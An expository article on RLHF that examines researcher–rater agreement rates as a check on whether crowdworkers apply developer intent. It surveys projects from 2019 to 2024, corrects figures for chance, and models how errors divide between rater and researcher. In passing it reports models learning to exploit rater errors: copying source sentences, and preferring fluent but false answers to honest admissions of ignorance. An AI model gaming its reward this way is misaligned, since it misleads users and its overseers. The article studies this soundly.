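# Researcher–crowdworker agreement as a check on whether raters follow developer intent

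## What the check is and why developers run it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. A developer shows paid raters two or more outputs for the same prompt, records which one each rater prefers, and trains the model to produce the kind of output they prefer. The raters work from instructions written by the developer's researchers, but a rater can misread those instructions, hurry, or have different taste. Some developers therefore check the raters by having researchers judge a sample of the same comparisons. They then calculate the researcher–rater agreement, which is the share of comparisons where a rater and a researcher picked the same output. Developers use it to decide which raters to hire and keep, and they cite it as evidence that the raters' choices reflect what the developer wanted.

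### How comparisons train a model

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a formula that scores a system's behaviour, and the system adjusts itself to score higher. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the appeal of human feedback to the difficulty of writing that formula in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Nobody knows how to write a formula for whether a household robot is being helpful, and if the formula is slightly wrong, the system may score well without doing the job. Helpful answers and good summaries are no easier to define in a formula, but people can recognise them. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

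In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI wanted a language model that writes good short summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, they gathered summaries from several sources, including the current model, earlier versions of it and the post's author. They sent pairs of these summaries to raters, who chose the better summary in each pair.

The researchers then trained a reward model, a second model that takes a post and a summary and returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the summary that the rater chose tends to get the higher number. If the two summaries in a pair, A and B, get the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

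1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model assigns a 50% probability to the rater choosing either one. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice, so confident wrong predictions receive the largest penalties.

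Last, the language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to write summaries that score well. The researchers subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts far from its starting point, partly because the reward model's scores are unreliable on text unlike its training data. They can then collect fresh comparisons of the updated model's summaries and repeat the process.

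People take part only in the first step of this process. The reward model learns about quality only from the raters' choices, so the developer has reason to worry about them. Random slips do limited damage because they largely cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, but a habit that many raters share does not. If raters lean towards longer summaries, the reward model will score length more highly, and the language model will write longer summaries. One known worry about the method that Kaufmann and colleagues list is that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgment.

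### Why researchers hand the work to raters

Stiennon and colleagues stated more explicitly than most that their own judgment was the standard. They defined the task as producing summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that are "as good as possible, according to our judgments". They hired raters because they could do only a limited number of comparisons themselves.

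The volume of data makes this easy to believe. Their published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons, and collecting the training data took raters thousands of hours; a full-time working year is roughly two thousand. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier OpenAI project that used 60,000 comparisons for its summarisation models. The business has grown since. Lambert (2026) puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, typically with weekly deliveries over some six weeks, and reports that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models. It is not public how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other AI models.

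Under the 2020 definition, a rater's opinion of a summary matters only as an estimate of what a researcher would have said, so the developer needs to know how accurate those estimates are.

In the 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues conveyed the task to raters at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, through written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. The raters rewarded something other than what the researchers intended, and the resulting models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. Having the same raters evaluate the finished model, which Ziegler and colleagues called "perilous", could not expose the problem because the model had been optimised to please those raters. High marks from them show that training worked, but not whether their judgments capture what the developer cares about. Checking that requires someone else's judgment, and in the 2020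 project the researchers provided it throughout. They showed new raters which summary they themselves had chosen and why, kept only those who met a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with the researchers, and continued to measure agreement during the work.

### The agreement rate

Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, define observed agreement as the share of items on which two people give the same answer. The rate depends on which answers are counted and how. Raters on the 2020 project marked their preference on a nine-point scale of confidence, but Stiennon and colleagues used only the direction of the preference. They also left out every comparison on which either the rater or the researcher was indifferent, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

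A rate of 70% sounds like a pass mark in an exam, but the scale does not start at zero. Someone who picks at random between two summaries will match a researcher half the time, so 50% is what a developer gets from a rater who has not read anything. With four options to choose from, as in the 2019 project, random picking matches 25% of the time. The same raw percentage therefore stands for quite different performances in the two designs. The usual correction asks what share of the possible agreement above chance the two people reached:

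(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A raw rate of 60% becomes 0.2 when there are two options and about 0.47 when there are four.

Raw agreement is also misleading when one category is much more common than the other. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, shows that two people who each put 95% of items in the same one of two categories will agree 90.5% of the time by chance alone. Preference comparisons mostly avoid this problem if the developer shuffles the order of the outputs, because the better one then appears on the left about half the time. A rater who always clicked on the left would match a careful researcher on about half the comparisons, which is the chance level. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call raw percentage agreement flawed in nearly all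 important respects, partly because only its top value, 100%, has a clear meaning. The OpenAI teams reported raw percentages and stated the chance level next to them. That lets a reader interpret a single figure correctly, but a reader who compares figures across projects has to correct them for chance.

Developers calculate agreement rates for three pairings. Researcher–rater agreement is the check itself. To measure rater–rater agreement, the developer sends some comparisons to several raters and sees how often their choices match, which takes no researcher time after setup. Researcher–researcher agreement serves as a benchmark because many comparisons are close calls, especially when both outputs come from the same model. Ziegler and colleagues point out that people who understand the task in the same way and try to be consistent still disagree a good deal on such pairs. Developers therefore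 ask whether raters agree with researchers about as often as researchers agree with one another.

### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with a standard

Researchers who study how people sort and label texts had terms for this well before RLHF. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a note for users of a text-analysis program, Krippendorff distinguishes stability, reproducibility (which he calls replicability there) and accuracy. Answers are stable if one person gives the same ones on a second pass, reproducible if different people working independently from the same instructions give the same ones, and accurate if they match a trusted standard.

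Agreement between raters measures reproducibility, while agreement between researchers and raters measures accuracy, with the researcher's choice as the standard. Stiennon and colleagues call the second measure "labeler accuracy". Raters can agree with each other without being accurate. If they all prefer the longer summary, they will agree on every comparison but may disagree with the researcher on most of them. High accuracy, however, guarantees a minimum level of agreement between raters. If two raters each match the researcher on 90% of two-option comparisons, they must match each other on at least 80%, because each differs from the researcher on only 10%.

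This is why Krippendorff ranks evidence of accuracy above evidence of reproducibility. But he also says that trusted standards for this sort of work are rarely available, and that anyone who had a standard for every item would have no reason to pay people to label them. A standard is therefore useful only for testing a small part of the data. The researchers are in much the same position, since they can judge some of the comparisons but have to trust raters for the rest.

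Carletta doubts that subjective labelling has any real experts, which calls into question whether a researcher's choice is a standard in this sense. When a study compares newcomers with the person who designed the scheme, Carletta argues, the result shows how well the written instructions convey what the designer thinks they convey, not whether the newcomers are accurate. Carletta allows an exception when a cheap procedure replaces a better and more expensive one, since it then makes sense to score the first against the second. A developer could claim this exception, with researchers as the expensive procedure and raters as the cheap one, but would need a separate argument that the researchers' judgment is better, because agreement between the two groups cannot show that.

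Something other than the written instructions may also have contributed to the agreement. Krippendorff wants labellers to work alone, using only written instructions, because discussion and undocumented training raise agreement without making the instructions clearer. The 2020 raters had a shared chat room, office hours with the researchers and regular feedback on their disagreements. This support makes sense for a developer who wants raters to choose as the researchers would, but an outsider who gave the same written instructions to new raters might get rather different data.

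### Whose view the raters apply

Scoring raters against researchers assumes that the raters' job is to apply the researchers' view. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. The designer chooses one belief, writes it into guidelines, and asks raters to apply it. In descriptive annotation, the designer asks raters for their own beliefs and treats the answers as a kind of survey.

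Disagreement means different things in prescriptive and descriptive projects. In a prescriptive project, it means that either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. In a descriptive project, it may be what the designer wanted to find out, and there is no outside answer by which to mark a rater wrong. If a developer wanted to learn what the public prefers but dismissed every rater who disagreed too often with the research team, the result would be a survey of people who think like the research team.

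An experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows how much instructions can affect agreement among raters. They split 60 participants into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group was asked for personal feelings and reached an average agreement of 73.9%. The second was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and given detailed guidelines, and it reached 93.7%. The third got the same question as the second with only a short definition, and its agreement was 72.5%, no higher than the first group's. Asking people to apply a standard had no measurable effect in this experiment unless the guidelines explained the standard in detail. The 93.7% measures how uniformly the group applied the guidelines, and the group could have applied a poor definition of hate speech just as uniformly.

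Röttger and colleagues say one merit of the prescriptive approach is that the guidelines put the chosen belief on paper, where others can challenge it. The summarisation project did this only in part. Its instructions to raters list six qualities of a good summary in rough order of weight, beginning with whether it represents the post well, but state that there are no firm rules for trading them off. Raters were to learn to make these trade-offs "through practice and feedback", so some of the standard existed only in the researchers' choices.

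Developer intent is what the developer wants the raters' judgments to reward. For summaries in 2020, that was close to whatever a small team thought. OpenAI has since made its intent more formal, and in 2024 it published the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* reports that the company meant researchers and data labelers to use the document as a guide when they create RLHF data. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have contributed to the text, anyone in the company can comment on it, and staff from several departments approve it. Because so many people shape the intent, one researcher's choice on one comparison is only an estimate of it.

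A researcher's label may not even be a good estimate of what that researcher thinks, because it is chosen in a few minutes, perhaps late in the day. The researchers' considered judgment, the choice they would settle on after enough time, information and discussion, can differ. Members of the 2020 team agreed with one another far more often on comparisons they had talked over. The considered judgment may also be mistaken, or suit the team and few others. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. This applies to a rater and a researcher too, especially when the researcher trained the rater, so their agreement does not show that the researcher is right. For tasks on which people disagree about what a model should do, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that researcher labels are probably the wrong "gold standard", and that people from the groups the technology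 affects should help to define good behaviour and work as raters.

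## What laboratories did and the numbers they reported

Some developers required raters to agree with researchers before hiring them, some trained raters towards agreement during the work, and some measured it only after collecting the data. How a developer used an agreement figure matters as much as the figure itself, because a rater who scored 80% on an entry test may do worse a month later, and an average over finished data comes too late to fix anything. Most of the figures below come from projects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta ran between 2019 and 2023. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones those projects trained, but a Polish project that began collecting data in 2024 used much the same procedure.

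### OpenAI in 2019: measuring after the fact

Scale AI handled quality control when Ziegler and colleagues collected their comparisons. It taught the task to a few trusted raters using the researchers' written description, had them label a large pool of items, and used the items on which several of them agreed as test questions. Freelancers then did most of the labeling with the test questions mixed in, and Scale dropped those who did badly on them. Scale also occasionally checked answers against a small number of labels from the researchers, but freelancers kept their jobs mostly by agreeing with Scale's trusted raters. If those raters shared a habit the researchers disliked, freelancers with the same habit would have done better on the test questions.

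Quality control was harder because OpenAI retrained its reward model while data were still arriving and so needed answers quickly. By the time Scale spotted a poor rater, some of that person's labels might already have been used in training. The researchers often noticed a fall in quality only after a training run had ended. The test questions also became easier to recognise, because Scale had drawn them from the original language model's outputs while the real items came from a model that kept changing.

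An earlier version of the task asked for scores from 1 to 10, which were even harder to check. Two good raters could use the scale differently, and their habits drifted as the model changed. When most scores were 7 or 8, a rater could also get past the filter with a simple strategy. Choosing the best of four outputs at least gave the researchers choices they could compare directly.

The team made that comparison afterwards, on two tasks. In the sentiment task, raters read a passage from a book and chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. In the other, they chose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. Five different raters had answered each query in a subset making up 5% of the total. The team sampled 100 of these queries and had two of the paper's authors label each one. On sentiment, the two authors chose the same option 62% of the time, and an author and a rater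 44% of the time. On summaries, the figures were 61% and 38%. Random guessing would have produced 25% agreement. Each figure has an error of about five points, as expected for 100 items, and the gap between 61% and 38% is far too large for that error to explain.

In the body of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues write that authors agreed with raters 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, but the appendix table gives those as the rates at which raters agreed with one another. The table is the safer source because it lists all three pairings with their errors. In the table, raters agreed with each other on summaries (46%) more often than they agreed with the researchers (38%), as would be expected if the raters shared a rule of thumb. The researchers suspected that raters mainly checked summaries for copied sentences, which is easy and would have let them work fast. The figures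 fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the eight-point gap is only about one and a half times the combined error, and on sentiment raters agreed with each other less often than with the researchers.

The 100 queries also came only from the original model, before training taught it to copy whole sentences. Nobody measured agreement on the copied summaries, so it could have been higher or lower than 38%.

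The researchers routinely judged the models' outputs themselves during the project because they knew they would do it honestly, but they were "epistemically uneasy" about publishing the results. They published only one, a count of how many summaries were factually accurate, based on 30 articles from each of two datasets.

### Agreement as a target in 2020 and 2021

OpenAI designed its next summarisation project to avoid the same problem. Instead of collecting labels while the model trained, Stiennon and colleagues sent raters large batches and retrained between them, which left time to check the work. They first did many comparisons themselves, then hired a few raters and talked through the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. They recruited that group through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid by the hour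 so that raters earned nothing extra by rushing.

New raters completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. In the main task, raters had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knows the story tends to miss. Most comparisons went to a single rater, but between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with the others and send them examples. The researchers fired the weakest performers and kept good raters for the length of the project.

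"Learning to summarize from human feedback" reports in its main text that raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, with an error of two points, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, with an error of four. The gap is about as large as the error on it, so the raters probably did as well as the researchers, rather than better.

These two figures cover only comparisons between summaries from one small model, which Stiennon and colleagues chose because it had the most researcher labels. The errors suggest that the first figure is based on a few hundred comparisons and the second on little more than a hundred. The researchers estimated agreement at 73%, give or take three points, for the whole set of comparisons used to train the reward model, weighting each rater by the amount of work they did. Agreement was also 73% in the evaluations behind the paper's main claim,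 that people preferred the new model's summaries to those written by the Reddit posters.

Agreement also depended heavily on which summaries people were comparing. It was about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, which were between two samples from the same trained model. It was about 85% for the best raters on the easiest, which were between a model's summary and one by the post's author. The researchers' agreement with one another also varied with difficulty, from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. A developer could therefore raise the reported rate considerably by including more easy pairs in the sample, even with the same raters.

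Two other measurements give some indication of how much of the disagreement was noise. Where at least three raters had labelled the same comparison, taking the majority choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. OpenAI still usually bought only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. After discussing comparisons with each other, researchers agreed on about 95% of them. That figure is not comparable with the others because the researchers' answers were no longer independent. It does suggest that most of their disagreements came from things one of them had at first missed or weighed differently, rather than from settled differences in taste, though some researchers may simply have given way.

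The researchers' judgments also affected which reward model OpenAI chose. Reward models trained on the same data differ slightly depending on random settings at the start, so OpenAI trained between three and ten versions and picked the one that best predicted a validation set, a collection of comparisons kept out of training. For each rater, the researchers worked out a confidence level on the nine-point scale above which they expected the rater's labels to match their own 80% of the time on average. OpenAI used only the validation labels above this cutoff, which might be fairly low for a careful rater and much higher for a careless one. It therefore chose the reward model by its performance on comparisons where the raters were confident and probably agreed with the researchers. It did not apply the same filter to the training data, where dropping the less confident labels made the reward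 model worse.

In 2019, raters strongly preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, and Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign that raters were judging the wrong thing. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found the same preference on news articles among better-trained raters. They went through examples themselves and generally agreed with the raters. So at least part of what looked like rater error in 2019 may have been a weakness in the human-written summaries.

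In 2021, OpenAI used the approach again for WebGPT, a model that searched the web and answered questions with citations. Prospective raters did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater. Over the project, researchers and raters agreed 74% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 73% of the time.

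OpenAI calculated those rates differently from the 2020 ones. Raters could call two answers equally good. When one person did so and the other had a preference, OpenAI counted half an agreement, whereas the 2020 team had excluded such cases. The rule keeps hard comparisons in the sample and raises the chance level slightly above 50%. For example, if a fifth of all ratings were neutral, and two neutral ratings counted as full agreement, two people rating at random would agree 52% of the time.

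Each WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes, much longer than most rating work. The rater had to judge how trustworthy each cited source was, mark every claim as supported or not, and then weigh these judgments together. OpenAI asked raters only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim, not whether the claim was true, because judging truth would have been difficult and subjective. The narrower question is easier to agree on, but a researcher and a rater can agree that a citation supports a claim that is false. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, so how well those five matched the researchers matters more for the trained model than the average across all contractors.

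### Agreement as an entry test

For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that OpenAI trained to follow users' instructions, OpenAI used agreement with its researchers mainly to decide which raters to hire. The prompts came from customers and raters and covered everything from brainstorming to summarising emails, and some were sensitive. OpenAI wanted raters who would notice harmful content, and it assessed candidates in four ways. Candidates flagged text that might upset people and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI compared both the flags and the rankings with researchers' labels. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and researchers marked those answers out of seven. Finally, candidates said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

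The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging, 75% agreement on comparisons, and six out of seven for the written answers. OpenAI called these cutoffs soft and chose the final group of about 40 people subjectively. A strict 75% cutoff would have been hard to meet if the comparisons were as difficult as those in the 2020 project, where researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

The screening test is the only published comparison between InstructGPT's raters and OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI reported the cutoff score but not the raters' results. The agreement rates it published for the period after hiring compare raters only with each other, and the hired raters agreed 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also recruited a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, to find out whether people outside the selected team would also like the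 model's answers. They did, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Each figure has an error of around one and a half points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If both groups judged similar material, the screening did not produce a more uniform team, though it may not have been meant to, since two of the four criteria concerned sensitivity to harmful content across different groups.

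OpenAI also changed the instructions. It told raters to put helpfulness to the user first while they were producing training data, then to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what it really cared about. Agreement measures how well raters follow the instructions they are given, so a rater who matched the researchers perfectly during data collection would have been following priorities that the researchers had adopted for convenience. OpenAI said openly that these priorities differed from its considered aims.

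In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 judgments on individual steps of AI-written solutions to mathematics problems. Raters marked steps as good, neutral or wrong. To join the main phase, they had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. OpenAI mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each of the ten rounds of collection, removed raters whose quality fell too far, and used common mistakes as teaching material.

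The standard was looser than in the summarisation work. Researchers marked the steps that it was "reasonable to label as incorrect", which allows more than one acceptable answer about where a solution goes wrong. The standard was also better founded, because mathematical solutions can be checked in a way that summaries cannot. Raters saw the correct final answer, and whether a step is wrong does not depend on the researchers' opinion.

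Meta gave candidate raters for Llama 2, its 2023 family of openly released models, four tests, two of which measured agreement with its own team. On one, a candidate had to match the team on 80% of the answers. The other had 31 questions that asked candidates to grade answers and rank them against each other. Meta first collected answers from several team members, and candidates passed if they agreed with the team on at least 27 questions, or 87%. Each question changed the score by about three percentage points.

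BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful answers that came out the same year, has the highest agreement figures. Agreement began at 60–70% and rose to 88–92%, and the team set a 90% bar for accepting work. About 70 raters checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, labelled it safe or unsafe, and ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Much of this work is classification under written rules, which people agree on more readily than on which of two decent summaries is better. The rise still shows how far a team can move its own raters when it keeps checking them.

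*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent account of an entry test. It describes a family of Polish language models built by six research institutions. The team began collecting preferences in September 2024. About 40% of the raters were researchers and trained specialists from the project, and the rest came through a contractor. The outside candidates had to score answers, correct bad ones and explain low scores in writing. The team selected raters from 70 applications, partly for their consistency with reference answers.

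In the project Kocoń and colleagues describe, every rater, internal or external, labelled 100 samples that experts had already labelled. Raters received individual reports and discussed their mistakes as a group, and only those who reached a threshold of agreement with the experts went on to real work. Kocoń and colleagues do not give the threshold's value. Senior reviewers later spot-checked batches for odd scoring patterns and for raters who skipped too much.

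Skipping affects which tasks an agreement figure covers. Raters could skip up to 40% of the ranking tasks if a prompt was vague, needed specialist knowledge or could not be resolved with a quick search. When scoring single answers, they could skip up to 5%. People disagree most on the kind of item they would rather skip, so the agreement rate for the remaining items will be higher than the rate for the full set.

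### Anthropic's decision not to filter by agreement

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's first large preference-collection project. Raters held open-ended conversations with a model, which offered two replies at each turn, and the rater picked one. In most conversations, raters asked for help of any kind and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

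The researchers wanted to test a training method, not to define "helpful" or "harmless", and they "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what the words meant. They hoped that varied raters and averaging across a crowd would make the data about as valuable as a smaller, closely checked dataset. This is close to what Röttger and colleagues call descriptive annotation.

Anthropic opened the task to US-based workers with a top qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. It read conversations by the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data at that point, and kept those whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated. It reasoned that people who write well and get the model into interesting discussions probably have better judgment about its answers. Reading a few conversations was also far easier than checking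 hundreds of choices. Anthropic hired more people through Upwork with similarly light vetting, and screened no one in either group on agreement with its researchers. It kept in touch with its chosen workers by Slack and email, and banned a small number whose data were very poor.

Bai and colleagues measured agreement only in retrospect, on about 320 comparisons held out from training. Researchers and raters made the same choice about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with OpenAI's results. That judgment is slightly odd, because they had told raters to follow their own intuitions, and perhaps it shows that they still considered the researchers' choices better.

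The 63% agreement on the 320 comparisons is hard to interpret. Anthropic had already removed comparisons where the rater expressed only the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement. But the raters had also asked the questions themselves, so they knew what they wanted. Someone who wants a quick recipe and gets a long one knows it is the wrong reply, while a researcher reading the exchange later has to guess. Some of the disagreement may therefore be the researchers' mistake, at least if helpfulness means helping the person who asked. Bai and colleagues suspected that they had drawn a bad sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate at predicting the raters' choices on it than on the full test set.

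On the same sample, Anthropic's largest reward model, which had learned only from raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Part of the reason is probably that a model fitted to tens of thousands of choices from many people averages out individual mistakes, as OpenAI's majority votes did. If so, a low agreement rate for single raters can understate how well the dataset as a whole reflects the researchers' view.

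A second comparison with the researchers' standard showed closer agreement. Anthropic had earlier written a test of paired answers in which the more helpful, honest or harmless one was fixed in advance, and the reward model picked that answer 86% of the time. Another laboratory had reported an average of 75% for people on the same test. The items were presumably clearer than ordinary conversation, so the 86% does not contradict the 63%. The result shows that a model could learn most of what the researchers wanted on clear cases from the data of raters who had hardly any instructions.

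On three items the model was confidently wrong, and all three set an honest admission of ignorance against a fluent answer containing misleading information. In the worst case, a question about American presidential elections, one reply said it did not know and suggested Google. The other gave a polished explanation with the wrong number of electors, and the model strongly preferred it. Anthropic had told its raters that "lying isn't helpful", but it did not expect them to check facts, and they often preferred replies that contained dead web links. Another possible cause, according to Bai and colleagues, is that people had written the misleading answers, while the model had trained only on machine-written text. The overall agreement rate does not show this weakness, because it counts a missed falsehood the same as a difference over tone.

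### The figures side by side

The fifth column below corrects each raw agreement rate for chance, so guessing scores 0. It does not adjust for differences in tie rules or item difficulty. Errors are as the developers reported them.

| Project | Options | What the figure measures | Agreement | Corrected for chance | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment | 4 | Researcher–researcher | 62% ± 5 | 0.49 | 100 queries, two researchers |
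| | 4 | Researcher–rater | 44% ± 5 | 0.25 | Same queries |
| | 4 | Rater–rater | 38% ± 2 | 0.17 | Queries with five raters each |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 4 | Researcher–researcher | 61% ± 5 | 0.48 | 100 queries, two researchers |
| | 4 | Researcher–rater | 38% ± 5 | 0.17 | Same queries |
| | 4 | Rater–rater | 46% ± 2 | 0.28 | Queries with five raters each |
| Stiennon and colleagues, one model's summaries | 2 | Researcher–rater | 77% ± 2 | 0.54 | A few hundred, judging by the error |
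| | 2 | Researcher–researcher | 73% ± 4 | 0.46 | Just over 100, judging by the error |
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | 2 | Researcher–rater | 73% ± 3 | 0.46 | Weighted by each rater's volume |
| | 2 | Rater–rater | 72% | 0.44 | Shared comparisons |
| WebGPT, 2021 | 2, ties allowed | Researcher–rater | 74% | about 0.48 | About 100 shared tasks |
| | 2, ties allowed | Rater–rater | 73% | about 0.46 | Not separately stated |
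| InstructGPT, 2022 | 4–9, ranked | Rater–rater, screened | 72.6% ± 1.5 | 0.45 if counted in pairs | About 40 raters |
| | 4–9, ranked | Rater–rater, unscreened | 77.3% ± 1.3 | 0.55 if counted in pairs | Separate group |
| | Ranked answers | Soft hiring cutoff | 75% | – | Screening test |
| Bai and colleagues | 2 | Researcher–rater | about 63% | 0.26 | About 320 comparisons |
| PRM800K, 2023 | 3 labels per step | Entry threshold | 75% | – | 30 questions |
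| Llama 2, 2023 | Mixed | Entry threshold, first test | 80% | – | One of four tests |
| | Mixed | Entry threshold, second test | more than 26 of 31 | – | 31 questions |
| BeaverTails, 2023 | Mixed | Agreement, early then later | 60–70%, then 88–92% | – | About 70 raters; 90% bar for accepting work |
| Kocoń and colleagues | 4 ranked, or scores of 1–5 | Entry threshold | No number given | – | 100 expert-labelled samples |

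In the corrected column, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about equally well in 2019 (0.48 or 0.49) and 2020 (0.46), although the raw rates were 61–62% and 73%. For summaries of Reddit posts, the raters' agreement with those researchers rose from 0.17 to about 0.5. The summaries and the people differed between the two years, and picking the best of four is harder in ways that the correction does not capture. Even so, the improvement is large, and it came in the agreement that OpenAI had worked to raise.

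Anthropic's 63% also looks closer to OpenAI's 2019 sentiment result than to its 2020 figures. Corrected for chance, the agreement rates are 0.26 for Anthropic and 0.25 for the 2019 result. Scale's trusted raters had set most of the standard in 2019, and Anthropic's raters had set their own. In both cases, researchers had little contact with raters, and the two groups agreed well above chance but well below the rate at which researchers agreed with each other.

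WebGPT's raters and the 2020 raters had almost the same level of agreement, near 0.46 to 0.48, even though the 2020 raters read short summaries and WebGPT's raters spent ten minutes weighing evidence. I think the more likely reason is that one company, using one method, kept selecting and coaching raters until they reached a level it considered acceptable, rather than that people agree about 73% of the time whatever the task.

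### How much published work says about its raters

These procedures are useful to outsiders only to the extent that developers document them. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how researchers in natural language processing (NLP) report on the people who label their data. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main NLP conferences and in one NLP journal. On a sample that people had also coded, the model agreed with the settled human answers about as often as two human coders agreed with each other.

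Authors usually reported where their raters came from (90.4% of tasks) and what expertise they had (86.5%). They said whether raters had been trained in only 18.7% of tasks, and made their guidelines available in 34.1%. They also often left out agreement values, especially in studies that used people to evaluate models rather than to build datasets, although readers of an evaluation most need to know whether the judges understood the question. Reporting improved steadily up to 2021 and then levelled off, even though the conferences introduced a checklist covering these details in 2022.

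Kunilovskaya and colleagues found papers by searching for words such as "manual annotation", which favours authors who take labelling seriously, so the true rates across the field may be lower. Their sample also leaves out reports that companies publish themselves, so it can't be used to judge how OpenAI's or Anthropic's current disclosure compares. The 2020 summarisation paper reports its training steps, its instructions, three kinds of agreement rate and the cases where agreement was worst, which is unusual for the academic field. For their later entry tests, OpenAI and Meta reported a pass mark but much less about what happened after raters passed.

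## What agreement with an imperfect reference can show

When a rater and a researcher choose different summaries, at least one of them has missed the considered judgment, but the agreement rate does not show which. Scoring raters against researchers counts every disagreement as the rater's error. The 2020 summarisation project published enough figures to divide the errors more fairly, given a few assumptions, though the results depend heavily on those assumptions. Unless credited to a source, the calculations below are new ones made from published rates.

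### Dividing the errors between rater and researcher

Suppose that each comparison has one considered judgment, A or B. A researcher working at normal speed gives it with probability r, a rater gives it with probability c, and a mistake by one of them makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They agree when both are right, which has probability rc. They also agree when both are wrong, because with two options there is only one wrong answer to give, and that has probability (1 − r)(1 − c). The sum rearranges to

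agreement = ½[1 + (2r − 1)(2c − 1)].

The terms 2r − 1 and 2c − 1 are the two accuracies corrected for chance, so the chance-corrected agreement rate is their product.

Two researchers with the same accuracy r agree at a rate of ½[1 + (2r − 1)²]. Stiennon and colleagues reported 73% agreement between researchers, so (2r − 1)² is 0.46 and r is about 0.84. They also reported 77% agreement between researchers and raters. Putting that figure and r into the formula for researcher–rater agreement gives a rater accuracy c of about 0.90. On these figures, the raters gave the considered judgment more often than the researchers did. A rater who always gave it would have agreed with the researchers on only 84% of comparisons, because the researchers would have been wrong on the other 16%.

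*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general formula for this distortion. It concerns people who check a model's answers, but it fits researchers who check raters' choices equally well. If θ is the true share of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and α the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, then treating the checker as infallible shifts the measured accuracy by

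α(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ.

With θ at 0.90, s at 0.84 and α at 0.16, the shift is about −13 points, from the raters' true accuracy of 90% to a measured 77%. Anyone who knows s and α can reverse the calculation to recover the true accuracy, but a developer rarely knows them. In the two-option model, they can be calculated only by assuming that researchers make their mistakes independently.

Even if that assumption holds, the 2020 figures are too imprecise to rank the two groups. The published errors are single standard errors, four points on the 73% and two on the 77%. Moving the 73% by one standard error in either direction gives a researcher accuracy, r, between 0.81 and 0.87. Moving both figures by one standard error in opposite directions gives a rater accuracy, c, between 0.84 and 0.97. At two standard errors, c ranges from 0.79 to an impossible value above 1. Raters lead researchers by an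 estimated six points, with an error of about seven. Other figures from the same project put researchers ahead. On the data used to train the reward model, raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time, which gives an accuracy of 0.83 for raters and 0.85 for researchers.

The model also treats every comparison as equally hard. When a pair is nearly tied, there may be no considered judgment to get wrong, and the model then counts a random choice as an error.

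### Why agreement between researchers is not a ceiling

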